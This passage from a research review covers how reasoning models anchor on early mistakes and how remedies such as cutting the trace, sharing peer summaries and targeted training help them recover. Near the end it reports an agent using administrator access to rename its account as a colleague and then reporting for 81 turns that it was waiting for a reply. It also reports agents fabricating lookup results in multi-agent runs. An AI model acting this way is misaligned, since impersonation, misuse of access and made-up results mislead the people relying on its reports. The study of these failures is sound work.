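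Ballon and colleagues also tracked each model's answers along its own trace. Accuracy was 18 to 33 points higher after the full trace than when the model was forced to answer before any reasoning. Models therefore overturn many of their initial guesses, but Kang and colleagues found that they seldom overturn an answer once they have written it down. This is partly because a written answer is more likely to be right than an initial guess.

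### Why checks fail

The simplest explanation for an uncorrected mistake is that the problem is too hard for the model. A model that can't solve a problem from scratch is unlikely to solve it by re-checking, whatever it wrote first. Consistent with this, Qwen3-8B fixed a much larger share of its errors on MATH-500 than on AIME. An experimenter could test the explanation by taking traces with a wrong first answer and comparing the model's accuracy when it continues them with its accuracy when it starts the same questions again. Difficulty is enough to explain the failures if fresh attempts do no better, but if they do much better, the earlier text is contributing to the failures. The text that Yang and colleagues injected clearly did contribute, because the models could solve most of the questions without it. The revision counts don't include such a comparison, so difficulty may account for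 many of the wrong answers that models kept.

A second explanation is that the prefix contains too little evidence against the mistake. By the time a model re-checks, it may have written thousands of tokens that support the error, with only the original question to contradict them. If so, new evidence should help more than further thought. In a case that fits this explanation, Khan and colleagues gave o4-mini a tool for running code and a River Crossing puzzle with 20 pairs. Its first plan failed in its own simulation, so it switched to another that worked. Without the tool, it had called some smaller, solvable versions of the puzzle "logically impossible". This is only one case, and running code also saves the model from tracking every move itself.

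If wrong reasoning affects a model only as evidence, it should do about as much harm in the user's message as in the model's own trace. An experimenter could test this by putting the same wrong reasoning in each place and keeping the task fixed. Yang and colleagues' recognition test moves the reasoning but also changes the task, so it doesn't show whether location alone makes a difference.

The check may also reuse the assumption it should test, as when a model rechecks the travel times in the car-wash question. The best evidence for this explanation is the 29 failures in which the model checked its work only within the wrong problem. If the explanation is right, models should catch slips in calculation more often than misreadings, and what a check goes back to should matter more than the number of checks. A direct test would insert a slip or a misreading at the same point in a trace and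 compare how often the model repairs each. Yang and colleagues' incorrect and misdirecting thoughts are close to this test, and both did severe harm at full length. But the incorrect thoughts came from a much weaker model and may contain misreadings too.

Training may also be part of the cause. A reward for the final answer is the same whether the model was right the first time or corrected itself. It also rewards needless re-checks after a correct first answer. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. The models' first answers became 4.6 and 7.7 points more accurate, while the gain from later revisions rose by only 0.3 and 0.1 points.

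Training models on more examples of correction doesn't seem to make them correct themselves more often. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on sets of traces in which the share containing a successful correction ranged from none to all. In every case, the models followed a wrong answer with a right one only about 4–6% of the time, and the rate didn't rise with the share of corrections.

Rewarding the check itself works better. Han and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which isn't a reasoning model, to write an answer, judge it, and revise it if the judgement was negative. Before training, only 41% of the answers it judged correct on mathematics problems were correct. A stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate judgements raised this to 75%, but average accuracy across eight benchmarks barely changed, going from 43.6% to 43.9%. A second stage that also rewarded successful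 revisions raised accuracy to 48.0%, only slightly above the 46.7% reached by a more conventional method that rewarded only final answers. Han and colleagues didn't test whether the training also helps a model recover from an error injected into its reasoning.

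## Is "underthinking" the same failure or the opposite one?

Some of the best-known work on reasoning traces describes a failure that looks like the opposite of anchoring: models give up on good ideas too quickly. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, named this "underthinking". In their main example, QwQ-32B-Preview works on a problem with two equations that resemble ellipses. The model's first idea, setting the two expressions equal, could have led to the answer. But the model drops it after 411 tokens, goes through 24 more lines of thought over about 7,270 tokens, and then guesses.

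The study mainly compared right and wrong answers from this model and DeepSeek-R1 on competition mathematics and GPQA-Diamond. On average, wrong answers used 225% more tokens than right ones and switched thoughts 418% more often.

These figures don't show that switching causes wrong answers. The models switched more on harder problems, where they also fail more often. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that speculative new ideas appear more often and later in failed traces, possibly because models switch after earlier attempts have failed. Models that switch more also don't necessarily do worse. In *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), Kimi K2.6 switched more often per token than GLM 5.1 or DeepSeek V4 Pro and also solved the most problems.

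### How the study scored underthinking

To divide a trace into thoughts, Wang and colleagues first collected phrases that signal a change of direction, such as "alternatively". They then used Llama-3.3-70B to find these phrases in each trace and classify each one as a real change or a habit of style. They counted the text between two real changes as one thought.

The researchers also had to check whether models were abandoning promising thoughts or never having any. They gave two R1-Distill models the problem, its correct answer and a single thought, and prompted each to rate its confidence that the thought could lead to the answer. If either model gave the top rating, the thought counted as correct. By this test, over 70% of wrong responses contained at least one correct thought.

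That figure may be much too high. In a check on 90 thoughts, the two judges accepted 10 of the 55 wrong ones as correct. If they made such errors independently at that rate, they would accept at least one thought in 70% of traces made up of six wrong thoughts. Errors within one trace are probably related, which would reduce the effect, but a long trace still gives the judges many chances to make one.

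The underthinking score $U$ is one minus the average share of tokens that the $N$ wrong answers used to reach a correct thought:

$$U = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{c_1}{n_1} + \frac{c_2}{n_2} + \dots + \frac{c_N}{n_N}\right)$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of tokens in wrong answer $i$, and $c_i$ is the number up to the end of its first correct thought. If a wrong answer is 10,000 tokens long and its first correct thought ends at token 2,000, it scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The ellipse trace scores 0.946. An answer with no correct thought scores 0, because there was no promising thought to abandon. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.65 on the hardest MATH-500 problems and 0.37 on AIME 2024, though it got only eight of the AIME problems wrong.

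The score doesn't count switches, so it doesn't distinguish underthinking from some kinds of anchoring. Suppose a model leaves a good idea at token 2,000 and spends the remaining 8,000 tokens on one wrong method that it never questions. It has switched once and then anchored, but it scores 0.8. A model that misreads the problem from the start will usually have no correct thought, so its trace scores 0 however often it switches.

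### Making models switch less

If switching does cause errors, reducing it should raise accuracy. Before choosing each token, a model gives every candidate a raw score, which the software converts into a probability. Wang and colleagues subtracted 3 from the scores of switching words during the first 600 tokens of each thought. This cuts their odds by a factor of about 20, so a word with a 50% chance drops to about 5%.

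| Model and problems | Accuracy without and with penalty | Switching words per trace |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview, AIME 2024 | 38.3% → 44.1% | 16.1 → 13.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, GPQA-Diamond | 57.6% → 59.1% | 21.1 → 7.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, hardest MATH-500 | 83.1% → 83.7% | 12.6 → 5.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 61.4% → 64.1% | 8.2 → 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 73.8% → 74.8% | 13.8 → 5.7 |

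Accuracy rose every time, so some switches probably lose right answers. But the largest gain came with the smallest reduction in switching, and removing more than half of R1's switching words raised its accuracy by only one point, so those switches can't have lost it many right answers.

Later results with the penalty are mixed. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried it on four models in *SteadyThought*. On AIME 2024, two models gained 2.9 and 2.1 points, one barely changed, and Qwen3-8B lost 3.8. They also tested a blunter method that suppresses words like "wait" throughout the trace. It reduced R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's accuracy from 60.4% to 49.2%, evidently because models need some of their switches.

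In *SmartSwitch*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to block only switches away from promising thoughts. When the model writes a switching phrase, a separate reward model rates the thought that the first model is about to leave. If the rating is above 0.7, the software deletes the switch and inserts a prompt to explore the thought further, at most three times per problem. Reported accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 28.9% to 40.0% for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and from 79.5% to 86.7% for QwQ-32B.

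These gains look fragile. With a threshold of 0.69 or 0.71 instead of 0.70, the smallest model's accuracy was only 30.0%, and QwQ-32B's fell to 73.3%, below its accuracy without the method. There is no obvious reason for such a small change to matter so much. The paper describes its scores as averages over 32 responses, yet every SmartSwitch score on the two 30-problem AIME sets corresponds to a whole number of solved problems. Averages would rarely produce that pattern, so the scores may come from single runs, and chance may account for much of the improvement.

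Peng and colleagues instead trained models to recognise when to persist. At each switch, they blocked the switching words and made the model finish its current thought. If it reached the right answer, they trained the model to prefer that continuation to the one it had originally written. Average accuracy across four benchmarks rose by 1.9 to 4.0 points, and traces became 19–35% shorter.

They also checked whether this training made models cling to bad ideas. They collected wrong first thoughts from the untrained models, placed each one at the start of a trace, and let the model continue:

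| Model | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 13.2% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.5% | 26.6% |

These figures rose, but they should have fallen if models relied on frequent switching to recover from a wrong start. The trained models were more accurate in general, which may explain the rise, but the result still suggests that a model can switch less without becoming more anchored.

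### Can a model switch too much and still be anchored?

Both findings could be true if models change their approach often but keep the same reading of the problem, as ChatGPT did with the car-wash question. They may give up on each approach too early while keeping that reading for too long.

This explanation fits some of the earlier evidence, such as the failures in which Yang and colleagues' model re-checked only the steps it took to answer the wrong question. It doesn't fit Jang and colleagues' rabbit puzzle, in which the model dropped a correct reading, or *Entertain, then Cancel*, in which most models changed how they interpreted "some" during the trace.

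No study appears to have tested the explanation directly. The underthinking studies count switches of any kind, and a change of approach can look the same as a change of interpretation. The closest evidence comes from cryptic crosswords, where the obvious meaning of a clue is misleading. For *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) trained small models with reinforcement learning and had GPT-4o look for traces in which the model abandoned its strategy partway. In a crossword, changing strategy usually means reparsing the clue, for example as a hidden word instead of an anagram.

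The 1.5-billion-parameter model did this in only 1.2% of its crossword traces. Those traces were right 20% of the time, compared with 10% for the others. But after the researchers controlled for the clue and the randomness setting, the difference shrank to about three percentage points, which could be chance. In mathematics, shifts occurred in 2.6% of traces, and those traces were less accurate than the others, even on the same problem.

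So this model rarely reinterpreted a clue, even in a task that rewards doing so. But it rarely changed strategy in mathematics either, so the result doesn't show that interpretations are more fixed than strategies. The rates also depend heavily on how changes are detected. For DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics, the paper gives a rate of at most 0.25% in one place and about 5% in another, while Wang and colleagues counted about 14 switching words in an average R1 trace on AIME.

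A direct test would use problems with two plausible readings that lead to different answers. The experimenter would start some traces with the wrong reading and others with the right reading but a wrong method, and make the evidence against each mistake about equally clear. Judges would label the reading and the method in every later thought. If the explanation is right, models will drop the wrong method much more often than the wrong reading. If they drop both about equally often, the explanation is wrong.

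The labels would also have to show both failures in the same traces. Otherwise, models might abandon good methods on problems they read correctly and keep wrong readings on other problems, where they rarely switch methods. Both findings would then be true, but neither would explain the other.

### How an unspoken guess can cause re-checking

A model that holds on to an early answer may also re-check more. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that models form a guess as soon as they read a question and re-check when their reasoning leads to a different answer. Asked how many Rs are in "strawberry", DeepSeek-R1 counts three, then writes "But I thought strawberry has two Rs". It recounts the letters several times before answering three.

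Dang and colleagues measured the guess by making each model skip its reasoning and answer immediately, 64 times per question. They then compared these guesses with the model's answer after reasoning. Across three models and three question sets, traces were 21–43% longer in the half where the guesses were further from the final answer. The reasoning before the first written answer was about the same length in both halves, so harder questions don't seem to explain the difference.

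The first of two causal tests on R1-Distill-Qwen-14B deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the model first wrote an answer in its trace. The reasoning after that point became 31–53% shorter, while accuracy rose on three sets of harder problems and fell slightly on letter counting. This fits the idea that returning to the question revives the guess. But the model also needs the question to check its answer, so it may have stopped sooner because it could no longer check. If it had misread the question, it would also have lost its best chance of noticing.

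The second test changed the guess itself. Dang and colleagues chose 500 letter-counting questions that the model guessed well, then fine-tuned the model on statements that answered them wrongly. As a control, they trained another copy on wrong statements about different questions. They also did the reverse, teaching the model the right answers to 500 questions it guessed badly.

| What the model learned | Tokens written | Accuracy |
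|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to the test questions | 455 | 83.4% |
| Wrong answers to other questions | 356 | 89.5% |
| Right answers to the test questions | 412 | 76.6% |
| Right answers to other questions | 601 | 67.0% |

Wrong guesses therefore made the model write more, and right ones less. This is good evidence of cause and effect, though only for one model on a very simple task. So a trace full of "wait" may come from a model that is anchored too strongly on its first answer. Such anchoring often only wastes time, much as repeated reasoning did no clear harm in TopoBench, but the wrong guesses here also lowered accuracy by six points.

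### How the first word can set the style of reasoning

The amount of switching can also depend on the first word of the trace. *Beyond the Opening* showed that this word affects the trace's length, and Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, found that it also affects accuracy. DeepSeek trained the R1-Distill models on both straightforward solutions and traces with frequent re-checks. Starting a trace with "Okay" tends to produce backtracking, while starting with "To" tends to produce a straightforward solution.

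When asked to add 66 and 50 in base 7, R1-Distill-Llama-8B began with "First", worked straight through and answered 116. When the researchers made it begin with "Okay", it checked its work by converting to base 10 and got the right answer, 146. But more checking isn't always better. When asked for the capital of Greece, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B answered Athens if it started with "The", but reasoned its way to Thessaloniki if it started with "Okay".

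Nguyen and colleagues suspect that models learn such arbitrary commitments from examples that show a choice without the reason for it. They tested this by training two small models on chains of equations that split into two branches, only one of which leads to the requested variable. The example solutions always took the right branch but included no reason for choosing it. As training continued, the models got more questions right on a single attempt but became less likely to get at least one right answer in many attempts, which the researchers call a loss of coverage. The models were also highly confident at the split even when they chose the wrong branch, and reordering the equations could change their choice.

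When each example began with a line explaining the choice of branch, the loss disappeared. After the full training, at least one of 32 attempts was right on nearly every question. This is strong evidence that unexplained choices in training can cause early commitment, at least in small models on an artificial task. The R1-Distill models may have learned their two styles in a similar way, but the study didn't test this by retraining them. If they did, a trace that constantly changes direction may be following a style the model settled on with its first word.

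### Which meaning a paper intends

Papers use "underthinking" and "overthinking" in several ways. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) even includes too little reasoning on hard problems in its discussion of overthinking.

| Source | Term | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Underthinking | Leaving a promising thought too soon, scored only in wrong answers |
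| Zhang and colleagues | Underthinking | Writing thoughts shorter than a set limit, such as 100 tokens, whether or not they are promising |
| Peng and colleagues | Underthinking | Switching away from a promising thought, even if the final answer is right |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Underthinking | Checking too little on a question that needs care |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Overthinking | Reasoning at length about a question that needs little |
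| Dang and colleagues | Overthinking | Reasoning redundantly, especially after reaching an answer |
| *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* | Overthinking | Reasoning redundantly, or matching effort poorly to difficulty |

The same trace can count as overthinking or underthinking. Suppose a model finds a correct solution in its first 2,000 tokens and then spends 8,000 more trying other methods. If it returns to the right answer, Dang and colleagues would call the extra work overthinking, Peng and colleagues would call it underthinking, and Wang and colleagues would leave the trace out of their underthinking score. If it ends with a wrong answer, Wang and colleagues would give the trace a score of 0.8.

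## What gets a model off a wrong start?

Testing remedies for wrong starts can also help show what causes them. If the text a model has already written keeps it from correcting a mistake, removing that text should help more than letting the model think for longer. If the question is too hard for the model, neither should help much. If the question itself tends to lead the model to a wrong reading, a fresh attempt will probably go wrong in the same way.

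Telling a model to backtrack or check its work did not measurably help on the TopoBench puzzles. Penalizing words that signal a change of approach does not help a model whose current approach is wrong. Stronger remedies delete part of the trace, add evidence from other attempts, or retrain the model.

### Cutting the trace before the mistake

In *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested deletion directly. They collected 6,000 traces from four open-weight models with 4 to 120 billion parameters, on 1,500 mathematics problems that at least one of the models failed. They split each trace into segments at paragraph breaks and had another model, GLM-4.7, find the trap index, the position of the earliest wrong commitment. A wrong commitment is a false assumption, an unjustified leap or a bad simplification that restricts the reasoning after it. Minor arithmetic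 slips don't count.

They also measured how hard each trap was to leave. They cut the trace at points after the trap, preferably where the model had questioned the mistake or tried another method, and sampled $N = 36$ continuations. The escape probability is the share that reached the right answer:

$$p_{\text{escape}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[y_n \text{ is correct}]$$

where $y_n$ is the $n$-th continuation. If 9 of the 36 are right, the escape probability is 0.25.

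In a sample of 484 wrong answers, the judge found a trap in 89%, ranging from 93% for the smallest model to 80% for the largest. A high rate is expected, because nearly every wrong answer contains some mistake that the model didn't correct. The judge also had the right answers, which makes mistakes easier to find. Two human annotators checked 100 of its labels and agreed with 93%. But in 406 of 4,680 usable records, the judge labeled the model as never escaping its trap even though the final answer was right. Chen and colleagues removed those records before using the labels for training.

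The position of the traps is more informative. About 44.4% fell in the first fifth of the trace, more than twice what an even spread would give. Part of this excess comes from the judge's instructions to choose the earliest candidate.

Chen and colleagues then compared three places to cut a trace and resume:

| Model | Right after a cut at the trap | Right after a cut at a later self-check | Right after a random cut |
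|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 13.9% | 9.5% | 4.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-8B | 16.5% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17.5% | 6.7% | 4.3% |

Removing the mistake worked better than resuming from a point where the model was already checking its work, as we would expect if the earlier text makes the error persist.

However, some of this gap would appear even if the model corrected itself well. Suppose a model solves a question on 40% of attempts. In a trace that ends in a wrong answer, the chance of success starts at 40% and falls to zero, so some of the text in between must have lowered it. Averaged over failed traces, continuing from an early cut should therefore work at least as well as continuing from a later one. The informative results are where the chance drops and how much remains after the drop.

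More than four in five restarts at the trap still failed. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the models solved the same problems when restarted from the question alone, so the comparison doesn't show how many of these failures happened because the problems were hard. Early traps may be common, but they were easier to escape than late ones. The escape rate was 16–20% for traps in the first fifth of the trace and 10–11% for those in the last fifth, possibly because an early mistake leaves more room for correction.

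Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to read a trace, without access to the right answer, and predict its trap index and escape probability. If the predicted probability is at least 0.6, the system leaves the trace alone. Between 0.1 and 0.6, it cuts the trace just before the predicted trap and lets the model continue. At 0.1 or below, it makes the same cut and also either samples more randomly or adds an instruction to rethink the problem completely.

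Averaged over five sets of mathematics and science questions, this raised accuracy by 1.7 points for the 4-billion-parameter model, 4.6 for the 8-billion and 1.5 for the 20-billion, but lowered it by 1.4 points for gpt-oss-120b. It also used 31% more tokens than ordinary sampling.

Restarts can throw away good work. When the system restarted at every trap it detected, gpt-oss-20b averaged 69.1% on four of the question sets, below the 71.5% it reached with ordinary sampling. Finding the exact trap also made only a small difference for this model, since cutting every trace at a fixed point, such as a quarter of the way through, came within 1.3 points of the full method.

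gpt-oss-120b may have shown no gain because the small diagnostic model diagnosed its traces poorly. The diagnostic model detected 99% of the traps in traces from the 4-billion-parameter model but only 56% of those from gpt-oss-120b. It picked the exact segment for 29% of the traps it detected across all four models.

The deletion experiment in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* suggests that early text still affects the larger model. Its results differ by model and by which abandoned branch the researchers removed:

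| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Branch replaced by a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, first | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Replacing the detailed working on a failed idea with a short summary helped R1 nearly as much as deleting it, so most of the harm came from the working rather than the mention of the idea. For gpt-oss-120b's first branch, the summary barely helped.

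One of Chen and colleagues' examples comes close to a misreading. In a geometry problem, the model assumed in segment 12 of its trace that the corners of a polygon lay on a circle. The system cut the trace just before that assumption and had the model continue from there. The model didn't make the assumption again, so it reached the right answer.

### Passing notes between attempts

Other attempts at the same question can supply the contrary evidence that a single trace lacks. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) first measured how much a short bad opening lowers accuracy. For each of several models, including QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the researchers chose ten AIME 2024 questions that the model sometimes solved. They kept the first 15% of one wrong trace per question and sampled 16 continuations. Accuracy was nearly 20 points lower than with no fixed opening.

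They call this the prefix dominance trap. The questions were within the models' reach, so difficulty alone can't explain the drop. Openings from failed traces should lower accuracy somewhat, but a notably large share of the drop came in the first 15%. With ten questions per model, the size of the drop is only a rough estimate.

LeaP helps a model recover from a bad opening by running many attempts in parallel. Every few thousand tokens, each attempt writes a summary of at most 256 tokens and receives summaries from two or four others. A bad opening lowered R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's score by 19.88 points without LeaP and by 7.81 points with it.

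LeaP also helped without fixed openings. QwQ-32B averaged 67.4% accuracy on four benchmarks with independent attempts. It averaged 72.0% when each attempt received the four summaries least like its own, 71.8% with four random summaries, and 71.0% with the four most similar. The variety of the summaries seems to matter, but the method of choosing them makes little difference.

In a test with longer openings, the exchange raised R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's accuracy from 28.8% to 41.9% even when none of the openings came from a right answer. But the 28.8% baseline means that some attempts were already recovering without help, so there were correct ideas to pass on. The researchers also report gains on questions that a model had failed in all 32 independent attempts. The model may still be able to solve such questions on its own, since a question it solves 2% of the time has about an even chance of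 producing 32 failures.

The summaries had the most influence early. After 8,000 tokens, 18% of QwQ-32B's attempts had disagreed with the summaries and then changed course, compared with 6% after 24,000 tokens. This fits with models becoming more committed as they write, although an attempt that does not change course late may also be right. In one case, QwQ-32B mentioned that its peers had sent comments, wrote "But since I'm alone, I'll proceed", and continued as before.

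In one published example, the fixed opening does misread the problem. The problem asks for the greatest number that is less than a certain squared length for every rhombus of a given kind, which is a lower bound, but the opening starts looking for an upper bound. With LeaP, the model gave the right answer, 480, after a peer's summary suggested it. However, the model had already switched to the minimum in its own summary before seeing any others, and the formula it wrote there gives 480. Without LeaP, the model also switched to the lower bound but calculated it as 80. In both cases the model corrected the misreading by itself, and the peers helped at most with the calculation.

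### Training from the middle of a failed attempt

Restarts and summaries leave the model itself unchanged. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, tried to teach a model to recover. Reinforcement learning compares several attempts at a question and makes the better ones more likely, so the model learns most when some attempts succeed and others fail. If the chance of success is $p$ and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the standard deviation of the reward is

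$$\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

This is 0.5 when $p$ is 50% but only 0.22 when $p$ is 95%. A model therefore learns little from questions it nearly always gets right.

Kim and colleagues found 2,147 questions that R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B solved in 121 to 127 of 128 attempts. For each question, they took one of the rare wrong attempts and tried keeping the first 10% to 90% of it. They chose the length from which the model recovered closest to half the time, then trained the model to finish the problem from there.

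Training on questions with wrong openings added raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 40.6% to 44.5%. Training on the same questions without the openings gave 40.7%, so the gain came from the openings. Training on the same number of new, harder questions gave 44.0%.

They also tested recovery directly on 131 questions, using the first 30% of a wrong or right attempt as the opening:

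| Model | No fixed opening | Opening from a wrong attempt | Opening from a right attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
| After training | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |

The trained model lost about half as much from a wrong opening. Higher accuracy alone doesn't explain this, because the model trained on new questions was nearly as accurate overall but lost 16.9 points. The trained model also gained less from a right opening. The difference between the two kinds of opening shrank from 32 points to about 19, which suggests that the model learned to rely less on earlier text in general rather than to tell good text from bad.

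That trade is worthwhile if wrong openings are common, but it could do harm on problems like the infertile rabbits, where the model should have kept its first reading. The study covers only one small model and only mathematics. Each model's openings also came from its own attempts, so the models didn't all face the same mistakes.

### Penalising early confidence

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, tried to stop models from committing early. They cut each trace at every tenth of its length, forced several answers at each cut, and measured confidence as the share that matched the final answer. They then calculated the rank correlation between confidence and the position of the cut. If confidence rises steadily, the correlation is close to 1. A trace with a correlation below 0.4 counts as prematurely confident.

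A trace that starts at 95% confidence and stays there gets a low correlation, as intended. But so does one whose confidence fluctuates, because the measure depends only on the order of the values, not their level.

A model that audited traces from two other models, each with 32 billion parameters, flagged more reasoning flaws in the prematurely confident traces. The difference was large on commonsense questions (0.47 flaws per trace against 0.17) but small on GPQA (2.78 against 2.50). This correlation doesn't show that early confidence causes the flaws.

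For training, Gai and colleagues used six cuts and measured how often the forced answers were correct, instead of how often they matched the model's own final answer. They multiplied the six values by the weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.5, added up the results, and subtracted a multiple of the total from the score that decides how strongly training reinforces the trace. Four simple cases show what this rewards:

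| Forced answers during the trace | Weighted total | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Right throughout | 0 | None |
| Wrong throughout | 0 | None |
| Wrong in the first half, right in the second | −0.9 | Bonus |
| Right in the first half, wrong in the second | +0.9 | Penalty |

The method mainly rewards traces that move towards the right answer. A model that stays anchored on a wrong answer from start to finish gets no extra penalty, although it still misses the ordinary reward for a correct answer.

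The largest gain came on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. On a hard version, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy was 19.1% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 61.1% with the new method. The share of traces with a flaw fell from 93.5% to 45.5%. When Gai and colleagues applied the adjustment only to traces with a correct final answer, accuracy still rose by 24 points. The rest of the gain probably came from partial credit for traces that reached the right answer at some point but ended with a wrong one.

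Gains on competition mathematics were more modest. A 1.5-billion-parameter model went from solving 11 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems at least once in 64 attempts (36.7%) to solving 13 (43.3%).

Premature confidence was more common in larger models before reinforcement learning, at least among three Qwen3 models answering chemistry questions. The problem could therefore get worse as models grow, but larger models can also answer more questions correctly before reasoning, and early confidence does no harm when the answer is right. Gai and colleagues didn't start their trained models from a wrong opening, so the results show better reasoning overall but not necessarily better recovery from a wrong start.

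### When every attempt misreads the question

These remedies change different things, and each one needs something to work with:

| Remedy | What it changes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive restart | Removes text from the trace | A new attempt that avoids the mistake |
| Exchange of summaries | Adds attempts and shares their findings | An attempt with a better idea |
| Failure-prefix conditioning | The model's parameters | Questions the model usually solves but sometimes fails |
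| Confidence penalty | The model's parameters | Known answers, and traces that move towards them |
| New wording or instructions | The prompt | Someone who suspects what the model will miss |

If a model reads a question correctly in a share $r$ of independent attempts, the chance that it does so at least once in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-r)^n$, so more attempts help only if $r$ is above zero. When $r$ is 5%, 16 attempts give a 56% chance, though a majority vote would usually still pick the wrong answer.

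The car-wash question may be such a case for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which never answered the bare question correctly in Jo's pilot study. Cutting the trace wouldn't help, because the question that produced the misreading would remain. Pruning weak first steps, as Liao and colleagues did, wouldn't help either if every first step starts from the same misreading. Exchanging summaries with peers would mostly give the model more copies of that misreading.

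Summaries from a different model might help if the two models fail on different questions. Wu and colleagues found that the weaker open-weight models in their study failed on mostly the same impossible requests. Claude Opus 4.7's failures overlapped least with those of the other models.

Reinforcement learning has the same limit, because the standard deviation of the reward is zero when every attempt fails, just as when every attempt succeeds. Kim and colleagues mention two earlier methods, BREAD and POPE, that avoid this by giving the model part of a correct solution during training. The equivalent for a misreading would be to start the trace with the correct reading and train the model from there. Training on other questions could also help if the model learned a general habit of checking what the user wants, but neither Kim and colleagues nor Gai and colleagues tested this.

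Changing the prompt has worked best so far. When Jo added the facts that the car was in the driveway and the user at home, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered correctly in 6 of 20 runs. With headings that made it state the task first, it answered correctly in 17. The model had the information it needed in the first case, but stating the goal did more to make it use that information. However, the same headings mostly failed inside the longer prompts of Jo's follow-up.

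Jo also challenged the wrong answers with a follow-up question: "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?" Without the headings or the added facts, the model corrected itself in 39 of 40 cases, even though its wrong answer and reasoning were still in the prefix. So the earlier text had little influence once something contradicted it. However, the follow-up question nearly gives the answer away, and Jo acknowledges that "Are you sure?" would have been a better test of self-correction. The model recovered in only two of the four cases where it had used the headings. Jo says this is because a structured argument is harder to abandon, but four cases are too few to tell.

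Wu and colleagues retested four models on the requests that the models had recognised as impossible but complied with anyway. When they pointed out the problem, or asked about the relevant fact without the surrounding task, each model correctly refused more than 90% of the time. A gentler hint to consider feasibility worked as well for only two of the four. Because the models had already noticed the problem, these results show that a model can be prompted to act on what it knows, but they don't show whether it can be prompted to abandon a reading it never questioned.

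Telling models to check whether a task is feasible before starting, a more general remedy, also worked. When Wu and colleagues gave two models this instruction, both avoided more traps across the benchmark, including in requests whose problem they might otherwise never have raised. Requiring an explicit verdict on feasibility helped less, perhaps because the models wrote the verdict and then proceeded regardless of it.

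Similar instructions failed in TopoBench, but there the model had to check its moves in a puzzle whose rules it already had, while this instruction directed it back to the request itself. Every request in Wu and colleagues' benchmark is impossible, so the benchmark can't measure how often the same instruction would make a model reject a reasonable one.

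## What happens to an early mistake when the model acts as an agent?

An agent is a model that acts through tools over many steps and sees the result of each action. In a reasoning trace, an early mistake can affect only the text that follows it. An agent can also copy the mistake into a plan, a file, a database or a message to another agent, where it remains even if someone deletes the trace. But the agent also gets new evidence from outside the model, such as a failed command, a page with the wrong date, or a colleague who doesn't reply.

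*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which that evidence didn't help. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent had administrator access to the company chat, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of searching the staff directory. It then sent the question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Two observations in the log showed what had gone wrong, but the agent never acted on them. Restarting the agent from an earlier point would not have undone the renamed account or the misdirected message, because both existed outside the model.

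### How a false belief spreads

Wang and colleagues traced how mistakes spread in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Most of the runs came from Magentic-One and CaptainAgent. Magentic-One uses an orchestrator to direct agents that browse the web, read files and write code. In CaptainAgent, a manager assembles a team of role-playing experts for each question. An annotator read the whole record of each run and identified the earliest mistake that led to the final failure.

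These mistakes occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible a median of 67% of the run later. In 42% of runs, the agent's mistake was to make a wrong decision despite having adequate information. In 26% it was to fabricate something, such as a lookup result it never obtained, and in 11% it was to misread or drop an observation.

Usually, a false belief first appeared in one agent's plan or notes. That agent passed it on in a message, and an agent then acted on it. Agents reused the wrong information a median of five times between the mistake and the failure.

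Passing a misreading to other agents can also remove the best means of correcting it, which is rereading the user's question. A model reasoning alone can still do this. In ten of the CaptainAgent runs, the manager gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the task. The agents that produced the answer never saw the real question, so they could check their work only against the wrong task.

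### Evidence that no agent used

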